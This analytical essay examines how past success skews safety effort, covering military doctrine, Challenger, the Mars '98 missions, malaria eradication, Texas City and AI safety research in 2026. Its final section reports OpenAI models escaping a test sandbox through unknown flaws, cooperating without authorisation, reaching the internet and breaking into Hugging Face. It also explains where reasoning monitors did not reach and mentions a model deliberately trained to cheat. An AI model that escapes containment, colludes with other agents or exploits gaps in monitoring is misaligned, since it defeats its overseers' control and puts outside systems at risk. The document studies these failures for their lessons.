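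Japan began the Pacific War with about six million tons of merchant shipping and acquired about four million more. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that 8.9 million tons had been sunk or put out of action by the end of the war, about 55% of it by submarines. Japan depended on imported oil and other materials, and an escort ship cost far less than a battleship. Building more escorts would probably have reduced the danger to the country more than building another battleship did.

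It is harder to show that the victory at Tsushima in 1905 caused the mistake. The US Navy had won no comparable victory over a major fleet, yet it also spent years preparing for a battleship clash in the Pacific. Officers in both countries had read the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who argued that command of the sea depended on defeating the enemy's main fleet. Japan's leaders also knew that American industry would outproduce theirs in a long war, so they planned for a short one, in which convoys would be less important.

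### France after 1918

French commanders ended the First World War with a method that had helped them win, which they called the methodical battle. Senior officers closely controlled each stage. Artillery bombarded the enemy, infantry advanced a short distance, and the infantry then waited while the guns moved forward.

After the First World War, the French army put much of its effort into artillery, fortifications and the procedures needed for central control. It did less to develop radio communications, large armoured formations and junior officers who could act without waiting for orders. It created light mechanised divisions in the 1930s but did not form its first heavy armoured divisions until January 1940.

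German troops crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May 1940. French commanders planned a counterattack for that night, but it did not begin until the next morning, when German tanks were already across. France signed an armistice less than six weeks later.

The French army still had good reasons for the methodical battle. More than 1.3 million French soldiers had died in the war, many in attacks without enough artillery support. From 1928, conscripts served for only one year, and a step-by-step method suited soldiers with so little training. Relying on junior officers' initiative would have required a different recruitment system as well as a different doctrine.

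France's commanders also made mistakes that did not follow from the doctrine. They left weaker divisions to defend Sedan and sent a strong mobile army, which could have served as a reserve, towards the Netherlands. The doctrine made the French response slow, but this would have mattered less with stronger forces at Sedan or in reserve.

### Germany after Poland

After Germany conquered Poland in about five weeks in the autumn of 1939, its army searched thoroughly for its own failings. *The German Response to Victory in Poland* (1981), by the historian Williamson Murray, describes how the army's high command collected reports from its units and was dissatisfied with much of what it learned. Some infantry had been reluctant to attack, marching columns had been badly disciplined, and many reserve units had performed poorly.

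The army spent the winter retraining. It also converted its four light divisions, which had proved too weak in Poland, into armoured divisions. Repeated postponements of the attack on France gave it more than six months for this work.

Murray's case shows that a victorious organisation can examine itself critically. The army used what it learned mostly to improve its existing method, which is still exploitation. That was probably the right choice, since the method had not failed and the next campaign was only months away.

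The generals had another reason to stress their army's weaknesses. Many of them thought an immediate attack on France would be disastrous, and in November 1939 the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, cited the infantry's poor performance when he tried to change Hitler's mind. The criticism may have been sound, but it also supported the generals' case against an immediate attack.

The habit did not protect Germany from overconfidence for long. After defeating France in 1940, German planners expected to beat the Soviet Union in one short campaign. They sent the army east in June 1941 with too little winter clothing and a supply system that could not support a long advance. An organisation's response to one victory is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to the next.

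### Opponents who adapt

An opponent may attack wherever the defences are weakest, whereas a pipe does not corrode differently because engineers have improved their inspections. The right division of effort against a hazard like corrosion can therefore be wrong against an opponent.

Suppose a defender has six units of effort to divide between two routes, A and B. An attack on an undefended route always succeeds, and each unit assigned to a route halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. In the past, 90% of attacks came by route A.

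| Units on A and B | Chance that an attack succeeds if the past pattern continues | Chance if the attacker picks the weaker route |
|---|---|---|
| Five and one | 7.8% | 50% |
| Three and three | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Putting five units on route A and one on route B is the best division if attacks continue to arrive as before. If the attacker can instead see the defences and choose a route, this division gives an attack a 50% chance of success, four times its chance under an even split. The defender read the record correctly, but the recorded attacks were made against different defences.

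An even split is best here only because a breakthrough does the same harm on either route. Suppose instead that a breakthrough does 100 points of harm on route A and 20 on route B. The attacker can then inflict an average of 10 points against the five-and-one division, compared with 12.5 against an even split. The best division is now four on A and two on B, which limits the average to 6.25. Concentrating effort can be right even against an opponent who adapts, if it leaves only the less harmful routes weakly defended.

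This was partly true of Israel. Its air force was so strong that Egypt gave up any attempt to reconquer the Sinai in one campaign and planned to stay within a few kilometres of the canal. Deterring a larger war should count among the air force's achievements, although a limited war was enough for Sadat's political purpose.

Egypt could also plan so precisely because Israel's methods were well known. In 1968 the Egyptian journalist Muhammad Heikal, who was close to President Nasser, published an analysis of how Israeli intelligence had made the air strikes of 1967 so effective. Opponents study successful methods, and the longer an organisation keeps one unchanged, the more time they have to find a way to counter it.

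### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

Historians study Israel in 1973, Japan in the Pacific war and France in 1940 partly because events went so badly, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often success leads to overinvestment or how much harm overinvestment does.

In a hypothetical group of 100 armies that have each won a war, 60 then concentrate on the methods that won it and 40 spread their effort more widely. A quarter of each group does badly in its next war, so concentration makes no difference. A writer who looks for victorious armies that concentrated and then did badly will still find 15 examples. To avoid being misled, the writer would also have to count the 45 armies that concentrated and did well, and the 40 that spread their effort, of which ten did badly.

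In 1956, Israel captured the Sinai while Britain and France destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground. Israel then gave tanks and aircraft a larger role, and in 1967 they won it a much greater victory. A history that ended there would make Israel an example of an army that was right to build on success, and such cases are easy to leave out. In the foreword to Gawrych's study, Colonel Jerry Morelock accepts that reluctance to change after a victory is sometimes what an army needs.

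Hindsight also affects how historians describe each case. Bronfeld points out that much of the writing on the Bar-Lev Line appeared after the 1973 war, often by commanders from that war. They judged the forts by how they performed against a full-scale invasion, although the army had built them mainly to protect soldiers from shelling, which they did well.

A fair study would need:

- a list of victorious forces chosen without regard to what happened to them later;
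- figures for money, people and training time spent on each method before and after the victory;
- similar forces that had lost or had not fought, to show which changes happened without a victory;
- assessors who judged each force's choices from documents of the time, without knowing the result;
- a record of political limits, available weapons and changes made by the opponent.

Such a study would also need far more cases than historians usually compare. Suppose armies that concentrate their effort do badly in their next war half the time, and others do badly a quarter of the time. A researcher would need about 58 armies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual 5% significance level. There may not be that many comparable wars with good records of how each side divided its effort.

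Comparing services or units within the same armed force might be more practical. They share a government, a budget process and often an opponent, so a researcher could ask whether those that had recently succeeded changed less than those that had recently failed. Israel's army and navy after 1967 are one such pair, but a convincing study would need many more.

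## Civil safety programmes that relied on past success

Investigators of civil accidents often publish budgets, staffing figures and lists of omitted tests, which historians of war rarely have. Four programmes left unusually full records: NASA's Space Shuttle, its low-cost Mars missions, the worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria, and BP's oil refinery at Texas City. These records show how managers allocated effort when results were good. All four programmes are well known because they went wrong, so, like the military cases, they cannot show how often success misleads an organisation.

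### Less safety work or the wrong mix

After a run of successes, managers may spend less on safety overall, or they may move effort from one method to another. In the earlier example with three methods, the company that overinvested in alignment training was left with 22 points of risk instead of 15. If it had instead cut its budget from eight units to six and divided the six as well as possible, 27 points would have remained. Getting back to 15 points would then have required more spending, whereas the company that overinvested only has to move two units.

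If a complacent organisation cuts every method equally, that is not evidence that success draws too much effort to the methods that worked. Budget cuts and overinvestment in those methods can still happen together, because managers who need savings may take most of them from the methods whose benefits are hardest to see.

### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

The Shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint sealed in hot gas. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. The damage recurred on later flights, but every crew returned safely, and NASA came to treat it as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, after 24 successful missions, a joint failed on a near-freezing morning. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

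The organisation researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988) described this as fine-tuning. Engineers build safety margins into a new system because they are unsure what it will face. Once the system has worked many times, the margins look wasteful, and managers trim them to save money or improve performance. Each success after a cut seems to confirm that the margin was unnecessary, so they keep trimming until the system fails. NASA had given the boosters thinner walls, narrower nozzles and more powerful fuel so that the Shuttle could carry heavier loads, and these changes put more strain on the joints.

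A programme can keep a clean record for a long time while its managers cut safety margins. Suppose a rocket starts with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on each flight, and after every five successes managers trim a safety margin, which doubles the chance of failure. There is an 86% probability that the first 25 flights all succeed. The chance of failure on the 26th flight is then 3.2%, 32 times the original.

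NASA also drew strong conclusions from few flights. It declared the Shuttle "fully operational" after four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. At 95% confidence, four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, and even the 24 successes before the Challenger accident were compatible with a rate of nearly 12%.

NASA could have learned more from the damaged O-rings than from its count of successful flights. During a cold-weather launch in January 1985, hot gas eroded one ring about a sixth of the way through. Experiments had shown that a ring would fail only if a cut went three times as deep, or halfway through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Engineers normally use that term for a structure that can carry three times its expected load without any damage. The ring was not supposed to erode at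 all, and nobody understood the cause well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would be.

The flights without damage also provided evidence of a risk in cold weather. On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included them. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at about 19°C or warmer, and on all four of the colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been only about 0.3%.

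The commission found that several of NASA's safety and reliability offices lost capacity after the agency declared the Shuttle operational, apparently because NASA believed that routine flights needed less checking. The commission called this reasoning faulty. The boosters' maker set up a team in 1985 to redesign the seals, but its members complained that they could not get the people and support they needed. These findings mainly describe a cut in total safety effort and a failure to adequately support a known repair.

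NASA may also have neglected probabilistic risk analysis, though the evidence for this is weaker. This method estimates how likely each part is to fail and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole system. The Los Angeles Times gave a simple version for the next Shuttle to fly. If any one of 1,232 parts could cause the mission to fail, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking, the chance of failure would be about 1.2%. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to this kind of analysis contributed to the accident.

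NASA's resistance to numerical risk estimates dated from the Apollo moon programme. Analysts had predicted many astronaut deaths, and NASA stopped the work because the figures could have damaged the programme. The success of the moon landings made the estimates seem too pessimistic, but they may have been reasonable for the designs they described, since Apollo's engineers later reduced the risk with great care. NASA had stopped making the estimates before the landings, so success cannot have caused that decision, but it made the decision look right and gave NASA less reason to reverse it.

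### "Faster, better, cheaper"

In 1992 NASA's new administrator, Daniel Goldin, challenged the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of the agency's planetary missions, to work faster, better and more cheaply without compromising safety. NASA would replace a few large spacecraft with many small ones. Mars Pathfinder, the first Mars mission to follow the approach fully, landed on 4 July 1997 and put a small rover on the surface. The mission cost about $200 million to develop and was a great public success.

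NASA then lost two Mars missions within three months. Mars Climate Orbiter flew into the planet's atmosphere in September 1999, and Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its landing that December, along with two small probes that had travelled with it. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), led by Thomas Young, compared the cost of developing the orbiter and lander, which NASA managed as a single project called Mars '98, with the cost of Pathfinder:

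| Development cost, in millions of 1999 dollars | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (two spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparing for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 had to deliver two spacecraft and about three times as much science as Pathfinder for slightly less money. The team judged that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. The launch date, rocket, science and budget were largely fixed, so when the work proved harder than planned, the project could only take on more risk.

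Staffing was also thin. According to the summary report of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), the number of flight projects JPL ran at once rose in three years from between one and four to between 10 and 15. Experienced managers were retiring, so the laboratory gave many of the new projects to competent people who had not run one before. The manager of Mars '98 was responsible only until launch. A separate operations team then took over and had to fly four spacecraft at once with limited resources.

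The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators were too few, poorly trained and unfamiliar with the spacecraft. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, sent them data in English units when the specification required metric. Inadequate software testing did not catch the error, which caused visible anomalies during the flight to Mars. Nobody followed these up properly, and the team was not ready to make a final course correction that might have saved the mission.

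Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because of a flaw that engineers missed when they did not repeat a test. When the lander's legs unfolded, its touchdown sensors could send a false signal, and the software had no instruction to ignore it. The engines would then have shut down about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested the whole landing system, but with the sensors wired incorrectly, so the false signals did not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. NASA could not confirm the cause because the lander could not send data during its descent.

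Repeating the test would probably have cost very little compared with the lander, and it would have removed a large risk. The Mars '98 budget was therefore badly divided as well as too small. The share of the development budget for management, mission engineering and preparation for operations fell from 11% on Pathfinder to 6% on Mars '98, while the share for science and instruments rose from 7% to 20%. But this moved money from checking to science, rather than from one safety method to another with a better record.

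Pathfinder's success also came too late to explain the original budget, because NASA was already planning the two missions in 1995. Success may have made it harder for managers to ask for more money later, but the team attributed the shortage to Lockheed Martin's aggressive bid and to JPL managers' belief that NASA headquarters would accept no increase. The managers presented the project so favourably that headquarters thought they agreed with the limits.

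The Young team still concluded that "faster, better, cheaper" was sound if NASA applied it properly, and recommended keeping it. Three of the six missions the team reviewed had succeeded, and new technology had not caused any of the failures. The team did not object to the risks of trying something new, only to those of skipping established practices such as independent reviews and realistic tests.

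There is a good argument for buying more missions and accepting a higher failure rate. Suppose $400 million buys either one mission with a 95% chance of success or two with an 80% chance each. The two cheaper missions would produce 1.6 successes on average, compared with 0.95 for the single mission, and if their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 4%. But the two Mars '98 spacecraft shared a budget, a manager and an overstretched operations team, so the same shortages weakened both and their failures were not independent.

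### DDT and the malaria programme

Mosquitoes carry the parasite that causes malaria from person to person. Before the 1940s, health workers fought the disease with methods such as draining marshes, hanging nets and treating patients. They also had to spray the inside walls of houses every week to kill resting mosquitoes, but the insecticide DDT kept working for six months or a year. *Global Fight against Malaria* describes how spraying houses stopped transmission in Sardinia between 1946 and 1950 and how the United States eliminated the disease by 1951.

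In 1955 the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. In *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) describe how the programme came to depend almost entirely on spraying.

The theory behind it was strong. The malariologist George Macdonald had shown that killing adult mosquitoes was a far better way to stop malaria than reducing their number. A parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for about ten days before the mosquito can pass it on, so the mosquito has to live that long. In a common form of the model, the rate at which mosquitoes can spread malaria is proportional to

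m a² pⁿ / (−ln p),

where m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is how often each one bites people, p is its chance of surviving a day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs. Halving the number of mosquitoes halves the rate. Cutting daily survival from 90% to 80% reduces it by about 85%. Concentrating on DDT was therefore reasonable wherever mosquitoes rested on sprayed walls and the insecticide killed them.

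The programme went much further than giving DDT the largest share of the budget:

- Its planners abandoned draining marshes and preventing bites, which they saw as obstacles to the larger goal.
- At first they considered antimalarial drugs unnecessary, even as a supplement to spraying.
- They assumed that they already had all the knowledge they needed and that more research was superfluous.
- They preferred newly trained staff to experienced malariologists, who might want to adapt the plan to local conditions.
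- International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods.

These decisions rested on early successes in a narrow range of places. Critics had pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, where transmission was often intense and health services were weak. Most of sub-Saharan Africa stayed outside the programme.

Mosquitoes can also become resistant to an insecticide. Greek researchers had reported resistance to DDT in 1951, four years before the programme began. The programme's supporters used this as a reason to act quickly, before the most effective method stopped working. That was a fair argument for spraying a lot at once, but resistance was also a reason to develop methods that could replace DDT.

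Past results can give little warning of resistance. Suppose one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, and spraying kills 80% of the others in each generation. If offspring simply inherit resistance, the odds that a mosquito is resistant rise fivefold each generation. After four generations, spraying still kills 75% of all mosquitoes. Two generations later it kills only 31%. A manager who judged the method by its results would see a small decline, then a collapse, and would have little time to find a replacement.

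Staff were slow to recognise problems. Researchers confirmed in 1960 that some malaria parasites had become resistant to chloroquine, the main drug treatment, but the programme gave this little weight because it still expected spraying to stop transmission. It did not recognise that there were "problem areas" until the mid-1960s, after evidence from southern Mexico that mosquitoes were avoiding sprayed surfaces.

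Numerical targets made it harder to adapt. WHO's experts suggested figures for when a country could stop spraying against malaria, including fewer than 0.5 infections found per 1,000 people a year, later tightened to 0.1. They told local managers to consider the strength of their health services too, but managers soon treated the figures as automatic thresholds. A country could therefore stop spraying before it could detect malaria's return.

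Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, had been a model for training malariologists. It recorded fewer than 20 malaria cases in 1963. Conditions then worsened for four years and its surveillance system did not respond, although experts had known for decades that the country was prone to periodic epidemics. About half a million people caught malaria in the epidemic of 1968 and 1969.

In 1969 WHO's members accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future and should aim to control it instead. Resistance was one reason, but *The Global Health System* also lists tired donors, local opposition to spraying and the difficulty of eliminating mosquitoes in many environments. The United States had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria account, but its contributions had stopped in 1963.

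The programme also had considerable success in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*. These were mainly islands, relatively rich countries and a few poorer ones with good health services and seasonal malaria. Nájera and colleagues point out that most of the gains came where control programmes already worked well. *A sticky situation* notes that economic development may also have contributed by reducing transmission in the same years.

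Spraying was therefore probably the right main method in many countries. The mistake was to stop using and studying almost all other methods, even in places where spraying might not work. The early successes encouraged this, but they weren't the only cause. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* attributes the oversimplified, standardised programme to the campaign's humanitarian appeal and the urgency that followed.

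Malaria research suffered for years because the disease seemed about to disappear. Training scientists to study it seemed unnecessary, and support for work on new drugs and insecticides shrank. Research revived largely because American troops were catching drug-resistant malaria in Vietnam. In the 1970s, as money ran short, many countries kept spraying in their best-protected areas to preserve earlier gains, which concentrated resources where the problem was smallest.

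The planners of WHO's later, successful campaign against smallpox learned from these mistakes. They set out principles for each country to adapt, instead of detailed orders, and treated continuing research as essential. Smallpox was a different and in some ways easier target, so the contrast does not show how much these choices mattered.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Oil refineries have to control two kinds of danger. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which are fairly common and usually hurt one person. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases, which are rare but can kill many people at once. At Texas City, BP managers took success in personal safety as evidence of success in process safety.

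On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments failed to warn them that the tower was overfilling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack that BP had never connected to a flare, which would have burned it safely. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

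The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a programme, in place at the refinery since 1997, in which observers watched employees at work and corrected unsafe behaviour. In 2001 managers said that unsafe acts caused 90% of injuries and asked more workers to take part. They greatly expanded the programme's budget in 2004 and trained nearly everyone at the site, which recorded 48,000 observations that year. The observations did not usually cover process safety.

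In July 2004 the refinery told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was its "best ever", and a BP spokesman later said the rate had fallen by 70%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The standard American injury rate does not count deaths, so it excluded the three workers who died at the refinery in 2004.

Process safety got worse over the same period. Incidents in which oil, gas or chemicals escaped rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager said the on-time rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. The injury rate was the only safety measure that still affected those bonuses. It accounted for 10% of the payment, while cost measures accounted for half.

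Injury rates can fall while total risk rises. Suppose ordinary accidents at a refinery kill an average of 0.2 workers a year, and there is a 1% annual chance of an explosion that kills 15. Expected deaths are 0.35 a year. If a behaviour programme halves ordinary accidents while poor maintenance triples the chance of an explosion, expected deaths rise to 0.55. There would still be no explosion in 97 years out of 100, and the safety figures in those years would usually look better than before.

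BP set up a panel on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, led by the former Secretary of State James Baker. According to the panel's final report, quoted by the journalist Izundu, BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. The panel also warned that time without a process accident can make people complacent, so that they forget how their safety systems are supposed to work (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

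BP had evidence before the explosion that a good personal safety record did not show that the refinery was safe. A 2002 study found that the refinery's personal safety record was excellent but that poor equipment and missed inspections could lead to a major accident. In 2004 three BP process safety engineers, including the manager at Texas City, published the lessons of earlier accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They wrote that measures such as days off work were not a good guide to process safety.

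Managers continued to rely on people and procedures even after serious process accidents. Two of the refinery's three major accidents in 2004 were failures of process safety. In presenting them to BP's senior executives, site leaders mainly blamed workers for taking risks and following rules too casually, and proposed more training and discipline. In a strategy document that July, they had said they would rely on people and procedures instead of new equipment wherever possible. They accepted a smaller margin for human error in order to limit capital spending.

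That document is unusually direct evidence of a choice between methods, but it gives cost, not the improving injury rate, as the reason. Cost-cutting also began well before the injury rate reached its lowest level. Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After the two companies merged, BP set a target of cutting costs by 25%. The Chemical Safety Board's chair, Merritt (2007), testified that the refinery cut training posts by nearly 75%. It also removed one of the two operators who controlled the unit that later exploded and a neighbouring unit.

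A BP spokesman disputed the importance of these cuts, saying the company's own investigation had not identified past budget decisions as a critical factor in the accident. Total maintenance spending had risen by 33% in 2003 and 2004, although the Chemical Safety Board found that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Whatever role the cuts played, the equipment was getting worse while good injury figures gave BP's executives reason to believe that safety was improving.

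### Comparing the four programmes

| Programme | Main change in effort | What the successful record left out | Evidence that success misdivided effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | NASA trimmed margins and reduced safety oversight | Launches in near-freezing weather | Weak |
| Mars '98 | NASA spent far less on each spacecraft, especially on management | Missions with a much smaller budget per spacecraft | Weak |
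| Malaria eradication | Spraying replaced other measures and research | Tropical Africa and widespread resistance | Strong |
| Texas City | BP expanded behavioural safety while process safety weakened | Rare fires and explosions | Moderate |

The malaria programme supports the thesis most directly. Its planners had more money than earlier campaigns, yet they chose to drop methods that competed with DDT and openly gave its past success as their reason. The Texas City refinery is the next strongest case because it expanded one safety programme while neglecting another, but cost pressure could explain much of the neglect. To separate the effect of past success from that of cost pressure, a researcher would need yearly spending on behavioural and process safety, and a comparison with refineries that faced similar cuts but had worse injury figures.

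Most of the evidence from the two NASA cases concerns total resources rather than how they were divided among safety methods. The Shuttle's safety offices lost capacity when flying began to seem routine, and Mars '98 started with too little money for two spacecraft. These cases support the broader claim that organisations can become careless after success, or try to repeat a success with too little money, but they don't show that a favoured safety method took effort from the others.

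All four programmes drew confidence from results that did not represent the conditions they later faced, though this was not always obvious at the time. NASA could not have known from Pathfinder alone how much the mission's budget had contributed to its success. BP had less excuse, because its own engineers had said that injury figures did not measure the danger of explosions. Critics of the malaria programme had also raised the problem of Africa before the programme began.

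The remedy also depends on whether the budget was too small or badly divided. More money could have paid to repeat the lander test and to assign more navigators to the orbiter. In the malaria programme, extra money under the same rules would mostly have bought more spraying, even where mosquitoes had learned to avoid the insecticide or become resistant to it.

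## Where AI developers put their safety effort, and how it moved in 2026

Investigators could trace BP's safety spending through its budgets and bonus rules. AI developers publish few figures of that kind. The best public evidence of how they divide their effort is counts of research papers and what they disclosed after a series of testing incidents in 2026.

### What the paper counts show

A July 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

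The table compares these papers with the 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues counted. The areas are defined differently in the two counts, so small differences between the counts mean little.

| Area of research | Three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Three conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and human feedback | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
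| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | 298 (13%) |
| Red-teaming | No separate count | 286 (12%) |
| Safeguards | No separate count | 199 (9%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Monitoring | No separate count | 53 (2%) |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
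| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Of the 621 conference papers in the top row, 457 are on alignment training and 164 are on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work too difficult for them to judge unaided. These two topics and interpretability together make up 63% of the company papers and 55% of the conference papers.

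The focus of AI safety research also shifted before 2026. Robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities and monitoring grew from almost nothing.

The conference count mostly covers academic research. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together these make up at most about a tenth of the total, because some papers may involve more than one of the companies.

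*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic may have been publishing more about products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, rather than doing less safety research. The paper does not break safety research down by method, so it cannot show whether effort shifted from one method to another.

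### Why papers are a poor measure of budgets

Some safety work produces many papers and some produces almost none. Suppose a company has 20 people working on interpretability, who publish ten papers a year, and 60 working on containment, who publish nothing. A count of papers would suggest that the company puts all its effort into interpretability, although three-quarters of these people work on containment.

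Real companies' safety effort may differ almost as much from what they publish. The conference count doesn't include containment among its 17 areas. Much containment work is security engineering, which engineers have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference. Monitoring accounts for only 2% of the conference's safety papers, yet OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about a fifth as much computing as the inference it monitors.

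Conference counts also miss research that companies publish elsewhere. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described a model organism on its blog, in this case a model it had deliberately trained to cheat.

The classifications are uncertain too. A language model working from an abstract can misclassify a paper, and a paper that covers several areas counts towards only one. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

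Even an exact budget would not show overinvestment, because a method's share does not reveal what the next unit of effort would achieve.

### Why research is concentrated

Past success may be one reason alignment training accounts for a large share of the papers. Training on human feedback worked well on chatbots, so companies had reason to keep refining it. But it also made the product more useful, and Delaney and colleagues describe two further incentives for safety research, a better reputation and compliance with regulation. Feedback training protects a company's reputation because it is fairly good at stopping a chatbot from insulting people. Since companies had several reasons to fund this method, we cannot tell from its share of the papers how much past success mattered.

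Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs). Companies had published little or nothing on these subjects, and their incentives to study them seemed unlikely to grow much stronger. Two years later, unauthorised cooperation between agents was central to OpenAI's most serious incident. More papers might not have prevented it, but the incident shows that a subject can matter a great deal even when companies have little commercial incentive to study it.

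Commercial incentives explain less of interpretability's lead at the conferences, where most researchers do not sell AI models. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research doesn't require the largest models and produces results that are easy to publish. It therefore suits academics, regardless of how well it has prevented harm.

The best-known argument that researchers drift towards easier problems comes from Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, one newcomer works on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Another works on an easier problem and soon gets results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

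This process can narrow a field quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one get enough results to keep their funding. After two years, 32 people still work on the easy problem and two on the hard one, although nobody has compared how much the problems matter.

Wentworth's explanation, unlike a competency trap, doesn't require any success at making AI safer. Researchers only need results that funders can see, and work on some dangers produces very few. After an experiment in which its Claude models devised fixes for alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

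He also thinks most new researchers arrive through student clubs without the technical training to make progress on the hardest problems, so they turn to easier ones. He would recruit people with roughly the ability of someone with a physics PhD.

One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Another found the description of streetlighting insightful, but thought that researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

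The critics have a good point that extra effort on a problem may reduce risk very little if nobody knows how to start on it, however important it is. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. But he assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and offers no data on how they chose them, so he shows how a preference for easy problems could misdirect a field but not how often it does.

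### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers sometimes move away from a method they have put a lot of work into. Sparse autoencoders are an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on them extensively and released a large public collection of them in 2024.

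In March 2025 the team published disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better, including on kinds of request absent from its training data. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being, though it still considered them useful for some purposes.

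Organisations can abandon a good method after one unlucky result, as in the hot stove effect. The team had better grounds for its decision because it had compared the tool with an alternative that needed fewer resources on the same practical task. But it stayed within interpretability, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a company would move money from interpretability to something as different as containment.

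### Which safeguards were thin in 2026

OpenAI had strong safeguards in July 2026 but did not use all of them in the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test environment lacked the protections around the company's public products. Software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated, but the models got out through previously unknown flaws.

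OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs because it considered them the riskiest workloads. This was reasonable, but it depended on how the company ranked the risks.

OpenAI later estimated that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less prone to attack infrastructure in these tests. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour.

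OpenAI staff also missed chances to respond. According to the company's technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The models' activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the models were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

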